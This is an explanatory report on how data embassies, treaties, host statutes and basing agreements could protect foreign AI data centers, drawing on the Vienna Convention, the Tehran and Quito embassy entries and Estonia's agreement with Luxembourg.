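# Data Embassies, Basing Agreements and Legal Enclaves for AI Data Centers Abroad

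## What legal extraterritoriality means and what stays with the host

Extraterritoriality is a legal arrangement that exempts a site, its contents or its people from some local laws, or from their enforcement, without moving the border. Embassies are the most familiar example, and many foreign military bases have a version of it. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg gave embassy-like protection to a room of Estonian government servers in Luxembourg. Such a room is usually called a data embassy, meaning data center space abroad whose contents stay under the control of the state that put them there. Governments and companies are now discussing similar protection for US-controlled AI campuses in the Gulf. An AI campus is a very large data center site for training or running AI models, often planned at one gigawatt of power or more.

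Each case involves a host state, where the site is located, and a guest state, which uses the site or whose law the parties want to apply there. Diplomatic texts call them the receiving state and the sending state. An agreement between the two can close the site to the host's police and courts, but every cable, pipe and road to the site still crosses the host's land.

An embassy can depend on its host for power and water, as Argentina's embassy in Caracas did. Six members of the Venezuelan opposition took shelter there in 2024, and Venezuelan security forces surrounded the building. That December, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the six had gone 24 days without electricity and with limited water because state-owned companies had cut both. One of them, Pedro Urruchurtu, wrote in Forum 2000's *Argentine Embassy in Caracas Left Without Power* (2025) that employees of the power company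 Corpoelec had taken the residence's fuse. He put water deliveries at 2,000 liters every 13 days, or about 31 liters a day for each of the five people then left inside. Venezuela's interior minister called the group's allegations a "farce", according to ABC News' *Argentina accuses Venezuela of harassing opposition members sheltering at its embassy*. In April 2025, opposition leaders said the building still had no mains power or water, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuelan opposition pleads for assistance for asylum seekers at Embassy* (2025).

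### Jurisdiction, immunity and inviolability

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make laws for people and places, decide cases under those laws and enforce them. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025), a chapter of the American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, distinguishes these three powers. For example, a foreign diplomat who runs a red light in Washington has broken US law, because traffic rules bind diplomats too. But immunity, an exemption from the host's courts and from enforcement against property, stops a judge from trying the case. Inviolability stops the police from arresting the diplomat or searching the car. It bars host officials from entering, searching or seizing something without consent, and usually also requires the host to protect it.

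For a server room, inviolability matters more than immunity from suit. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) points out that immunity applies only when there is some link to legal proceedings, while inviolability needs no such link. An intelligence service that quietly copies a disk does not go to court, so immunity would not stop it. Raab-Gray and Marelli are lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps sensitive data in Luxembourg.

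### The Vienna Convention, article by article

Most of this vocabulary comes from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which 81 states negotiated in spring 1961. The convention had 193 parties by July 2024.

Under Article 22, the host's agents may not enter a mission's premises without the consent of its head, and the host has a "special duty" to protect the premises against intrusion and damage. The article also exempts the premises and the property inside from search, requisition, attachment and execution (the last two are ways to seize property for a court claim). In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introductory note for the United Nations, Denza reads the ban on entry as absolute, even in an emergency or when the building is being abused.

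Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so a file stays protected after it leaves the building. The drafters had paper in mind, but Raab-Gray and Marelli cite Denza's later view that the article has to cover cyberspace and computer storage if it is to keep anything confidential today. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar position on computers and drives inside missions, according to Shrivastava and Lakra's *Diplomatic Law Reimagined?*.

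Article 27 guarantees free communication between the mission and its government and forbids the host from opening the diplomatic bag. The one large exception is that a mission needs the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter. Denza calls this probably the most controversial issue of the 1961 conference. Only technologically advanced states ran such transmitters at the time, and other states feared propaganda broadcasts from buildings they could not inspect. One amendment would have required missions to follow the host's laws when using transmitters. The final compromise dropped that wording but kept the consent requirement, so the host could veto the only electronic channel that did not run through its own wires.

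Article 25 is the closest the Convention comes to a promise of utilities. It obliges the host to give the mission "full facilities" for its functions but does not mention electricity or water. JURIST's *Venezuela opposition members seeking refuge in Argentina embassy accuse government of siege* (2024) cited Article 25 alongside the Organization of American States' condemnation of the cuts in Caracas. A few months earlier, Argentina's Foreign Ministry had instead relied on the duty to protect the premises in *Argentina condemns acts of harassment against its Embassy in Caracas* (2024), its response to an earlier power cut that July. Both arguments are reasonable, since a mission can hardly function without light or water, but unlike the ban on entry, they depend on interpretation.

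Article 41(3) of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids the guest to use the premises in ways incompatible with the functions of a mission. A host that suspects misuse can expel staff or break off relations, but it still can't enter the premises. After shots from the Libyan mission in London killed a policewoman in 1984, the United Kingdom broke off relations with Libya, and everyone in the building left the country under immunity.

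Article 45 requires the host to still respect and protect the premises, property and archives after such a break, even in an armed conflict, and allows the guest to entrust them to a third state that the host accepts. Brazil took custody of the Argentine mission in Caracas in August 2024. Venezuela revoked that arrangement in September, according to ABC News' *Venezuela revokes Brazil's custody of diplomatic mission that's housing 6 Maduro opponents*. Brazil's foreign ministry replied that it would stay responsible until Argentina named a substitute acceptable to Venezuela. One of the people inside reported another power cut that weekend.

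Denza attributes states' general obedience to these rules to reciprocity. Every state both sends and receives diplomats, so its own people abroad are "in a sense hostages" to its good behavior. Reciprocity restrains hosts imperfectly, at least for utilities. In August 2025, unnamed Indian government sources accused Pakistan of curbing gas and water supplies to Indian diplomats in Islamabad, Firstpost reported. Reciprocity should be even weaker for data centers, because a country that hosts foreign data centers but has none of its own abroad has little to fear from retaliation in kind.

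### An embassy is not foreign soil

An embassy is not legally part of the guest state's territory, though many people believe it is. *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, on the Luxembourg government's official website, repeats this error and extends it to data centers, which it describes as being, like actual embassies, "sovereign territory of the country that owns the data".

The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Grotius treated ambassadors as if they were outside the host's territory. Völkerrechtsblog's *Is an Embassy "Territory"?* (2026) traces how that fiction gave way to the view that missions get the protection they need to do their work. By 1958, when a United Nations committee debated the draft Convention, governments already tended to prefer this "functional necessity" theory. The final text follows it. Article 21 refers to premises that the host helps the guest acquire "on its territory,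 in accordance with its laws". In *Fatemi v. United States* (1963), a US court held that an embassy is not the guest's territory, and that local police may enter to deal with an offense there if nobody invokes inviolability.

A tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, decided the point again in July 2025 in ICSID's *Spentech Engineering Limited v. United Arab Emirates*. Spentech, a Kenyan builder, had worked on projects at the UAE's embassy in Mogadishu and had a payment dispute with its client. It sued under a treaty that protects Kenyan investments in the territory of the UAE, arguing that the embassy counted as such territory. The tribunal dismissed the case at the first stage. It held that the embassy stands on Somali territory and that the Vienna Convention "does not assign sovereignty or sovereign rights" to anyone. Spentech also argued that its contracts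 were governed by UAE law and subject to the jurisdiction of UAE courts. The tribunal replied that a choice of law or court cannot override an investment's physical location. Spentech has begun annulment proceedings, according to IISD's *Spentech Engineering Limited v. United Arab Emirates*.

Völkerrechtsblog agrees with the result but explains it differently, saying that diplomatic immunities create exceptions to the host's authority but do not give the guest general regulatory authority. This explanation is more useful for data centers because anything not specifically excepted, such as the right to draw water from the local network, stays with the host. A contract clause that applies foreign law to the servers does not create further exceptions.

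### Why a company's building has no such protection

By default, a company's data center abroad has no exemption from the host country's law. Police with a warrant can search it, a court can seize the servers for a debt, and a regulator can order it to close. This applies regardless of the owner's nationality or how important the machines are.

The Convention doesn't clearly protect data centers. It covers premises "used for the purposes of the mission", such as representing the guest state and negotiating with the host. Shrivastava and Lakra argue that storing data performs none of these functions, so even a government's own server hall would be open to dispute. A guest state also can't make a building part of its mission simply by declaring it so. Equatorial Guinea tried this with a mansion in Paris, and in 2020 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's timely objection had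 prevented the building from acquiring diplomatic status.

The legal position is more complicated when a protected body rents space in a commercial facility. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that servers dedicated to one international organization could arguably make that part of the hall its premises, while space on shared servers would not, though they find no explicit endorsement of the idea. In both cases, the organization's data can remain its inviolable archives if it keeps control over them, so host officials might be free to enter the hall but still barred from reading that customer's files. A private AI company has neither premises nor archives in this sense. Its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are ordinary commercial property under the host's law.

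### Four legal forms

Anyone who wants more than that has to get it from the host, and the cases show four ways to do so. The oldest is diplomatic status, under which the whole Convention applies, but only to a building the host accepts as a mission.

Two parties can also write a special treaty for a purpose the Convention does not cover, as Estonia and Luxembourg did. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, in force since September 2023, draws on that treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data center without approval, but the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. This makes it weaker on entry than Article 22. In other respects it is stronger, or at least more explicit. It bans interference "by cyber means" and the interception of data in transit. If Luxembourg concludes agreements with other states on exchanging data for criminal investigations,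 it must make clear that they do not cover ICRC data. Where Luxembourg provides the room, it must give that room the same level of protection as its own data centers. Raab-Gray and Marelli describe no duty to maintain the power supply.

A host statute is a law of the host state that lets foreign law govern designated data or data centers. Bahrain has passed one. Because a host statute is domestic law, customers' governments do not have to negotiate treaties, but the host's legislature can also amend it without consulting anyone abroad.

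The last form is the lease or basing agreement, which gives a foreign state the use of land or facilities, usually for its armed forces. A lease on its own grants only that use. Exemptions from the host's courts need further clauses, which for troops, civilian staff and contractors are normally in a status-of-forces agreement (SOFA). Denza notes that drafters of agreements on foreign forces have sometimes used the Vienna Convention as a reference.

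### Confidentiality, possession and availability

The value of each of these forms depends on what the guest wants to protect. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the contents, possession means that nobody takes the equipment, and availability means that the site keeps running. Raab-Gray and Marelli use a single notion of information security that covers unauthorized access, disclosure, destruction and disruption. For a site on someone else's land, it is better to test the three separately, because a host can defeat one and leave the others intact. If the host taps a line, it learns the contents while the machines keep running. If it removes encrypted servers, it has the hardware but may never read the data. If it cuts the power at a nearby substation, it can shut the site down without entering it.

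The Convention protects confidentiality and possession most strongly, through flat prohibitions in Articles 22, 24 and 27. Its protection of availability is weaker and depends on the general words of Article 25 and the duty to protect. Encryption can keep the guest's data secret even from a host that ignores the law, but the only comparable defense for availability is self-supply, which means the site can run on its own power, water and stores when the host cuts it off. At the embassy in Caracas, self-supply depended on a single power source, which the occupants rationed for three months before it failed in the early hours of February 18, 2025.

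## When embassies were entered: Tehran in 1979 and Quito in 2024

No foreign site has stronger legal protection against entry than an embassy has under the Vienna Convention. That protection still failed in Tehran in 1979, when Iranian security forces stood aside while militants seized the US embassy, and Iran's leaders then chose to continue the occupation. It failed in a different way in Quito in 2024, when Ecuador's own police broke into Mexico's embassy to arrest a politician.

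### Tehran: a failure to protect, then a seizure by the state

In October 1979, the United States decided to admit Iran's former shah, overthrown in a revolution earlier that year, for medical treatment. American officials feared this would provoke violence against their embassy. They asked Iran for protection on October 21 and 22, and Iran's foreign minister promised it both times, according to the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment, *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran*. On November 4, during a demonstration outside, several hundred armed militants overran the compound and took everyone inside hostage. The chargé d'affaires, the diplomat then in charge of the embassy, was at the Iranian foreign ministry that morning and appealed for help in person. The government made no attempt to clear the building.

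The United States sued on November 29. Iran sent the Court two letters but never appeared. In its judgment of May 24, 1980, the Court divided the events into two phases because the seizure began as an act of private people and later became an act of the Iranian state.

The first phase was the attack itself. On November 1, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's religious leader, had urged students to "expand with all their might their attacks against the United States and Israel". The judges considered this too general to count as an order to storm an embassy, and the militants claimed credit for the plan, so the attack was not legally Iran's act. Iran was still responsible for its inaction. Its authorities knew their duty, knew from the embassy's calls that the need was urgent, had the means to act and did nothing. The judges attributed this to "more than mere negligence or lack of appropriate means".

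In the second phase, Iran had a duty to end the occupation but approved it instead. On November 5, the foreign minister announced that the government endorsed the militants' action. On November 17, Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the shah for trial and returned his property. The International Court of Justice held that this approval made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state and the militants its agents. From then on, Iran was breaking the ban on entering and searching the premises as well as its duty to protect them.

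The distinction matters for any site on foreign soil because a host can let a crowd seize a building without ordering it to. If the host then stays silent, it may be responsible only for failing to prevent or end the seizure. Its duty is to take "all appropriate steps", so a host that tried and failed might not be in breach.

In its letters, Iran called the hostages a "marginal and secondary" part of a larger problem, 25 years of American interference. It alleged in one letter that the CIA had been complicit in the 1953 coup. The judges replied that Iran had offered no evidence, and that even proven crimes would not have justified its conduct. Iran could have expelled the diplomats or broken off relations, but had done neither.

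### What the Court ordered and what freed the hostages

The Court had issued an interim order on December 15, 1979, calling for the hostages' release and the return of the embassy. Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected it the next day. In the May judgment, the judges unanimously ordered Iran to free the hostages, let them leave the country, and hand the embassy and its archives to a protecting power, a third state that looks after the guest state's interests. They also held, by twelve votes to three, that Iran owed reparation, but left the amount for later.

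The Court cannot enforce its own rulings. On June 9, the United States sent the judgment to the UN Security Council (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 June 1980 from the Permanent Representative*, 1980). But a permanent member had already vetoed sanctions against Iran in January. An American military rescue had failed in April, when equipment broke down and two aircraft collided during the withdrawal.

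The last 52 hostages left Iran on January 20, 1981, after 444 days and almost eight months after the judgment. The judgment may have helped to isolate Iran, but Iran let them go in exchange for concessions in the Algiers Accords, a settlement brokered by Algeria. The main leverage was the Iranian government assets that President Carter had frozen in November 1979, believing that Iran was about to withdraw its funds from American banks and repudiate its debts. Under the accords, the United States released the assets, part of which went to American banks and claimants, and promised not to interfere in Iran's affairs. It also withdrew its case, so the Court never set the reparation.

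### Quito: the police as intruders

Jorge Glas, a former vice president of Ecuador, had been living in Mexico's embassy in Quito since December 2023. Reuters' *Mexico tells World Court Ecuador embassy raid was illegal* (2024) described him as twice convicted of corruption and facing new charges. He was first convicted in December 2017 of taking bribes from the Brazilian builder Odebrecht, according to *De regreso a la Corte Internacional de Justicia* (Rodríguez Huerta and Aguilera Suárez, 2025). Mexico granted him asylum on April 5, 2024. That night, Ecuadorian police forced their way into the embassy and took him away.

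Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, said the country's security crisis called for "exceptional decisions" and that he could not let a convicted criminal escape justice, Mexico News Daily (2025) reported. In The Hague, Ecuador's lawyers accused Mexico of interfering in Ecuador's internal affairs by sheltering a fugitive, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice*.

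Ecuador can argue that Mexico should not have granted Glas asylum, because both countries are parties to the 1954 Caracas Convention on Diplomatic Asylum, which rules out asylum for people convicted of common crimes by ordinary courts. Mexico can answer that the treaty lets the state granting asylum decide whether the offense is political. But even if Mexico was wrong to grant asylum, the reasoning in the Tehran case suggests that Ecuador had no right to enter the embassy. Ecuador had already used one lawful remedy by expelling Mexico's ambassador the day before the raid.

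Ecuador's courts have not undone the arrest. El Imparcial's *Jueza que avaló la entrada de policías a la embajada de México* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Glas was still in prison and that a judge, Enma Tapia, had backed a ruling that his detention was lawful. Under international law, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. But the ruling means that a host's courts may not help a guest after a raid.

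Mexico broke off relations immediately, and the raid drew worldwide condemnation, as Van den Berg reported in *Mexico takes Ecuador to World Court over embassy raid* (2024). Ecuador closed its consular services in Mexico, so its citizens there had to apply for passports online, and Honduras's foreign minister tied normal relations with Ecuador to Glas's situation, according to Ecuavisa. Ecuador's foreign minister said the two governments would communicate through a third country, as Primicias reported in *Un tercer país sería "el canal diplomático" entre Ecuador y México*.

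Mexico and Ecuador have still not restored relations. *Noboa abre la puerta al diálogo con México, pero mantiene su postura* (Echeverria Vásquez, 2026) reports that Noboa offered talks in June 2026 without changing his position on the raid. Two weeks later, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, ruled out an early return to normal relations, according to La República's *México descarta pronta normalización con Ecuador* (2026). She then demanded that Ecuador admit it had invaded the embassy, as AFP reported in *México insiste en que Ecuador violó su embajada y el asilo diplomático* (2026). These consequences are real, but Noboa has been willing to accept them. Voters gave him a new four-year term in 2025, and Ecuador still holds the man its police entered the embassy to arrest.

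### The Quito case at the end of 2026

Mexico sued Ecuador on April 11, 2024. Ecuador filed its own case on April 29, accusing Mexico of interfering in the criminal proceedings against Glas.

Mexico also asked for an emergency order to protect its diplomatic property in Ecuador, but the judges declined on May 23. Corder's *Top UN court declines to issue preliminary orders in Mexico-Ecuador dispute* quoted the Court's president as saying that, given Ecuador's assurances, there was "at present no urgency". Ecuador had given guarantees on three occasions between April 9 and May 1, and AméricaEconomía explained that such a public commitment binds the state that makes it. Mexico therefore received a promise that was enforceable in theory, though Iran's foreign minister had also promised protection two weeks before the embassy in Tehran was seized.

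In both cases, the International Court of Justice (2024) gave the state that sued until April 22, 2025, to file its main written argument and the other state until January 22, 2026, to answer. Expreso reported in March 2026 that the Court had scheduled a further phase. The case was still open in early November, according to El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026). Mexico has waited more than two and a half years, whereas the judges in the Tehran case ruled less than six months after the United States sued, partly because Iran filed nothing. A judgment this late would be of little use to a guest whose main concern is keeping machines running.

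### Why hosts usually stay out

The entries in Tehran and Quito are exceptions. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London from 2012 to 2019. British police waited outside and entered only when Ecuador withdrew his asylum and invited them in. Venezuelan forces also stayed outside Argentina's embassy in Caracas.

Even revolutionary Iran protected other countries' missions. The day after the US embassy fell, a group invaded the British embassy in Tehran but was quickly ejected. On November 6, Khomeini ordered militants out of an Iraqi consulate. On January 1, 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded neighboring Afghanistan, a large mob attacked the Soviet embassy, but Iranian forces prevented serious damage.

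The usual explanation is reciprocity, as Denza describes. In its 1979 order, the Court said that nations of all creeds and cultures had observed "reciprocal obligations" to keep envoys and embassies inviolable. If a state raids an embassy, the embassy's government can expel that state's diplomats, close its mission or do less to protect it. A raid usually brings a one-time gain, but a state needs safe missions for as long as it has foreign relations. Other governments also have a reason to object, because if one state breaks the rule, others may too.

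But retaliation rarely takes the same form as the offense. After Iran took American diplomats hostage, the United States moved to deport Iranian students who had broken the terms of their visas, stopped buying Iranian oil, froze Iran's assets and limited the staff of Iran's embassy in Washington. It broke off relations in April 1980, but it did not take Iranian diplomats hostage. Most of the pressure came through trade and finance, where the United States was much stronger.

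Reciprocity also fails when a host wants what it could gain by entering an embassy more than it fears the consequences. Khomeini's government wanted the shah returned and a public victory over the United States, while Noboa wanted to capture one man. An AI campus could tempt a host more than either embassy did, because it may contain chips worth many billions of dollars.

### When only one side has a campus

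If a Gulf state seized a US-controlled AI campus and had no comparable site in the United States, the closest the US could come to retaliating in kind would be to raid that state's embassy in Washington. Such a raid would be illegal and would put American embassies at risk over a commercial dispute.

The host might still have a lot to lose. Gulf governments hold large investments in the United States, and a campus built around American chips would keep needing parts and replacements. Iran's frozen assets show that such exposure can eventually lead to a settlement.

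But that settlement took more than fourteen months, and a guest government would have to choose to tie a campus to the host's other interests, which would hurt its own banks, exporters or military plans. A host might reasonably doubt that Washington would freeze a partner's assets over a company's servers. Third countries would also have less reason to object to a raid on a campus than to one on an embassy, because nearly every state has embassies abroad and very few have AI campuses there.

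The best substitute is probably the host's reputation with other customers. A country that markets itself as a safe place for foreign data would lose much of that business after one seizure. That risk restrains a host only while it wants more customers, and it may matter least in a war or a change of regime. A guest could therefore ask the host for a more direct stake at the outset, such as a large deposit, held outside the host's reach, that the host forfeits if it enters the site.

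### The police at the gate

Embassies are legally inviolable, but in practice the host country's police normally keep people out. Iran usually posted 10 to 15 uniformed officers outside the US embassy in Tehran, with a contingent of Revolutionary Guards nearby. On November 1, 1979, Iranian forces kept about 5,000 demonstrators out of the embassy. Three days later, a smaller crowd of about 3,000 took the compound after the security personnel reportedly disappeared.

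An earlier attack on the same embassy shows how much a host's response can matter. On February 14, 1979, an armed group seized the embassy at about 10:45 in the morning and took 70 people prisoner. A deputy prime minister arrived at around noon with Revolutionary Guards, who ended the attack and gave the compound back. In November, the militants needed more than two hours to get past the steel doors to the upper floor, so help that came as quickly as in February would have arrived before they got through. They took another hour to reach the main vault. When Guards did arrive, they described their task as protecting "the safety of both the hostages and the students".

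Locks and walls delay intruders, which helps only if someone uses the time. In Tehran, the staff used it to destroy part of the archives. The militants ransacked the rest and published what they presented as embassy documents. In Quito, the intruders were the host's own police, so the embassy had nobody outside to call for help. A guest state can post its own guards, but a few guards cannot hold a building for long against the host's forces. Police also cannot stop a missile fired by a third state.

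A data center's operators can erase encryption keys much faster than embassy staff can shred files. Erasing the keys would keep the guest's data confidential, but it would also stop the work the machines were doing.

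## Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

When a crowd or the police seize an embassy, the guest state loses whatever it kept inside. Estonia would lose less if its data embassy in Luxembourg were seized, because the room holds copies and the originals stay in Estonia. The main danger is an attack on Estonia itself, so Estonia looked for a host far enough away to survive one.

### Why Estonia wanted a copy abroad

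In 2007, during a political dispute with Russia, cyberattacks took down the websites of Estonia's parliament, ministries, banks, newspapers and broadcasters, according to the news site AzVision. The attacks lasted 22 days, according to *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026). Estonia blamed Russia, and the Kremlin denied involvement. The attackers mostly flooded servers with traffic, which stopped services but left the records intact.

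An occupying army could also take the records. Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and Estonia, with 1.3 million people, shares a 294-kilometer border with Russia. Around that time, Estonia's president, Toomas Ilves, and its chief information officer, Taavi Kotka, told Microsoft that they were worried about "digital continuity", according to Microsoft's Tyson Storch in *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017). Estonia had no paper backup from which to rebuild the land register if an invader destroyed it. Kotka wrote that the state had to keep functioning "even in the direst of scenarios, including the loss of our territory", according to GovInsider's *How is Estonia building a ‘virtual data embassy’?*.

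For the first trial, in 2014, Estonia and Microsoft tried storing the state gazette, which publishes the country's laws, in a commercial cloud, AzVision reported. The gazette is public, so the trial put no secrets at risk. A joint research report by the government and Microsoft then described a "virtual data embassy", which would keep critical government information on cloud services in foreign countries.

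Estonia chose to keep its confidential registers on its own servers, in a room in a friendly government's data center. Patrick Houtsch, the director of Luxembourg's government IT center, said in an interview carried by Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud, but would not have had "the same guarantees" about protecting the information and knowing where it was. Luxembourg supplied data center services "along with immunity".

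### Ten registers and a late start

Luxembourg's government owns the data center, which is rated Tier 4, the highest grade on a common industry scale. A Tier 4 site has to keep running when any single piece of its power or cooling equipment fails. Estonia picked ten priority databases to store there, including the treasury's information system, the pensions insurance register, the business register and the identity documents database, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*. A fact sheet from e-Estonia (2020), which promotes the country's digital services, described regular backups and said Estonia could add databases later.

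Estonia planned to keep the servers' physical location secret, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*. Secrecy may help protect the servers from a third state's missiles or saboteurs, but not from Luxembourg, which provides the room and so knows where they are.

The project ran about a year and a half late. Marten Kaevats, a digital adviser to the Estonian government, had said the site would open on January 1, 2018 (Euronews, 2017), but the first four databases moved only in June 2019, with the other six due by that September. The treaty leaves the rent to be set by the two countries' IT authorities. The finance sheet attached to the bill in Luxembourg's parliament recorded no cost to the state budget from the privileges and immunities.

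No publicly known dispute has tested the arrangement since then, so its strength has to be judged from the legal text and the interests of the two governments.

### The agreement of June 20, 2017

Prime ministers Jüri Ratas of Estonia and Xavier Bettel of Luxembourg signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* in Luxembourg. Its ten articles set the terms for housing Estonia's servers. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, approved the agreement in November 2017 by 58 votes to 2. The parliament's file, *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), contains the official text, the government's commentary and the committee minutes.

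The recitals place the agreement "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention but add that the Convention is "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. The government's commentary states outright that the data center is not an embassy in legal or diplomatic terms and that the Convention does not apply to it. Estonia can therefore demand only what the agreement itself or some other rule binding Luxembourg entitles it to.

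The definitions in Article 1 limit the protection. The "premises" are a dedicated data center space that Luxembourg provides. The "equipment and licences" are assets that Estonia owns and uses to store its data. Rented servers would fall outside that definition, as would Luxembourg's own generators and cooling plant.

Article 2 requires Luxembourg to provide the premises in "full working condition" and to give Estonia's authorized representative access to them.

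Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition, attachment and execution. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, and the ban expressly covers administrative, judicial, military and police authorities. On its face, it also covers technicians from the state IT center that runs the building. But the agreement presumes approval "in case of fire or other emergencies" that need immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. It doesn't specify who decides whether an emergency exists, so at first the decision would fall to whoever was on the scene, probably a Luxembourg official.

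That exception is reasonable for a server room. An embassy usually has people inside who can let firefighters in, but a server room may be empty at night, and a fire there could spread to other customers' equipment. The exception also does less harm than it would in an embassy, because Article 6 separately protects the data even after someone has entered, so a firefighter who breaks down the door still may not copy a disk.

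Under Article 4, Luxembourg must take "all appropriate measures" against intrusion and damage. The Vienna Convention has a similar duty, but this agreement specifies that measures are appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself. The government's commentary describes Article 4 as a guarantee that the building meets NATO's standards for physical security, though the article does not mention NATO. If Luxembourg lowered its own standards, Estonia would have to rely on the commentary or the lease to demand better protection.

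Article 5 gives the equipment and licenses that Estonia installs "immunity from every form of legal process", so a creditor with a judgment against Estonia could not have the servers seized.

Article 6 classifies all the stored data and information systems as archives of Estonia and makes them inviolable. Estonia may use any code or encryption in its official communications and may send couriers. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the room's communications. When an unforeseeable event outside both states' control interrupts communications, the room gets the same priority as diplomatic missions. Some of the drafting looks borrowed from an older text, since the examples of protected storage devices include magnetic tapes and diskettes.

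Article 7 forbids Estonia from using the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose, which is to host Estonian government data. Estonia therefore could not sublet racks to a company and pass on the immunity. Luxembourg deputies also heard in committee in October 2017 that private companies could not have the same privilege.

Article 8 puts the agreement under international and European Union law, supplemented by Luxembourg law where applicable. The committee's report gives tax rules as an example of the local law that still applies. If negotiation fails, either state can take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final and binding. Each state has two months to appoint one, and those two choose the third. If seats are still empty after three months, either state can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill them.

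This is a better remedy than many guests have, because Luxembourg cannot block it by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. It is still slow, since the agreement sets no deadline for a decision and does not provide for emergency orders, though the arbitrators write their own rules of procedure and could allow such orders. Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires member states to settle disputes about the EU treaties within the EU's own system, so the arbitrators might have to leave part of a case to the EU's Court of Justice.

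Article 9 allows amendments only if both states agree in writing. Article 10 lets either state end the agreement without giving a reason, on 24 months' notice, which is ample time to copy ten databases to another country.

Article 10 also covers the situation Estonia feared most, a foreign occupation. After termination, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it protects its own archives and pass them only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". An administration installed by an occupier might well claim to be that representative. The agreement does not specify who would judge such claims, so Luxembourg would in practice decide by choosing which Estonian government to recognize. The United States set an encouraging precedent when it refused to recognize the Soviet annexation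 of Estonia in 1940, and Estonia's consulate in New York stayed open throughout the occupation.

However, this safeguard begins only "after the termination of the Agreement", and an invasion would not terminate it. The room would therefore stay inviolable, and there might be nobody with clear authority to approve entry, replace a failed disk or pay the rent. Estonia can reduce that risk by naming a representative who lives abroad.

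### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement does not mention electricity, cooling or the roads to the building. If the grid operator disconnected the data center on government orders, that would not breach Article 3. Article 5 would protect Estonia's servers from the courts but would not keep them running.

Estonia's best argument would rest on the phrase "full working condition" in Article 2, which has little meaning for a data center without power. The parliamentary committee read the article as making Luxembourg responsible for maintaining the site. Luxembourg could reply that the phrase describes the room only at handover. Estonia could also argue that a power cut restricts the room's communications, contrary to Article 6, or counts as damage under Article 4. I would be surprised if arbitrators accepted a deliberate cut-off by the host, but their ruling would come months after the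 generators had run out of fuel.

Article 6 gives Estonia priority in restoring communications after an accidental blackout, but no article gives it priority in restoring power. Luxembourg imports most of its electricity, so a serious shortage might begin outside its control.

The promises about daily operation are in other documents, a lease and a service-level agreement that Estonia and Luxembourg signed in October 2017, according to Microsoft. A service-level agreement normally sets targets for uptime and repairs, and the usual remedy for missing them is a reduction in fees. That remedy works well when a chiller fails but badly in a political dispute. Later proposals address the problem more fully. *Data embassies*, a 2025 report by Greene and Herakleous for the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, includes power resilience among the technical provisions of a data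 embassy treaty.

The agreement grants no privileges or immunities to individuals, according to the Chambre des Députés file. This omission was deliberate, and it means Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian technician on the way to the room unless the technician had diplomatic status for some other reason. EU membership partly makes up for this, since Estonians can travel to Luxembourg and work there without a visa.

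### Monaco's agreement

Monaco followed Estonia to Luxembourg in 2021 for a different reason, its small size. It covers about three-quarters of a square mile, so a disaster that destroyed its servers would probably destroy any backup on its territory too. According to NBC News' *Data security meets diplomacy*, Monaco's chief digital officer, Frédéric Genta, said the government wanted a copy several miles from the original site, which is impossible inside Monaco.

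Monaco's main need is therefore a reliable, distant copy that it can restore after a fire or flood. A clause about a missing government matters less to it than to Estonia, whose main worry is occupation. Unlike Estonia, Monaco is outside the EU and cannot rely on membership rights to fill gaps in its agreement. Both countries have nevertheless put their copies in Luxembourg, whose reputation as a host now depends on treating each of them well. Reputation was a motive for Luxembourg from the start. Its government presented the Estonian project as part of a strategy to make the country a European "center of trust" for data, and officials told deputies that the economic benefit lay mainly in Luxembourg's standing with other states and international institutions.

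### What kind of legal creature it is

Lawyers disagree about how close the room comes to being an embassy. In a 2019 paper, Nick Robinson, Laura Kask and Robert Krimmer examined whether the Vienna Convention applies to it. Kask had worked on the project for Estonia and described the agreement as the first of its kind between two governments. According to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, rejects the label "digital embassy" because he thinks it misleads the public about what is a protected data vault.

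In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its own territory, and that the 2017 agreement "assigns diplomatic status to the data centre" through a special bilateral regime. This is hard to reconcile with the Luxembourg government's statement that the site is not an embassy, but both positions derive Estonia's rights against Luxembourg from the agreement.

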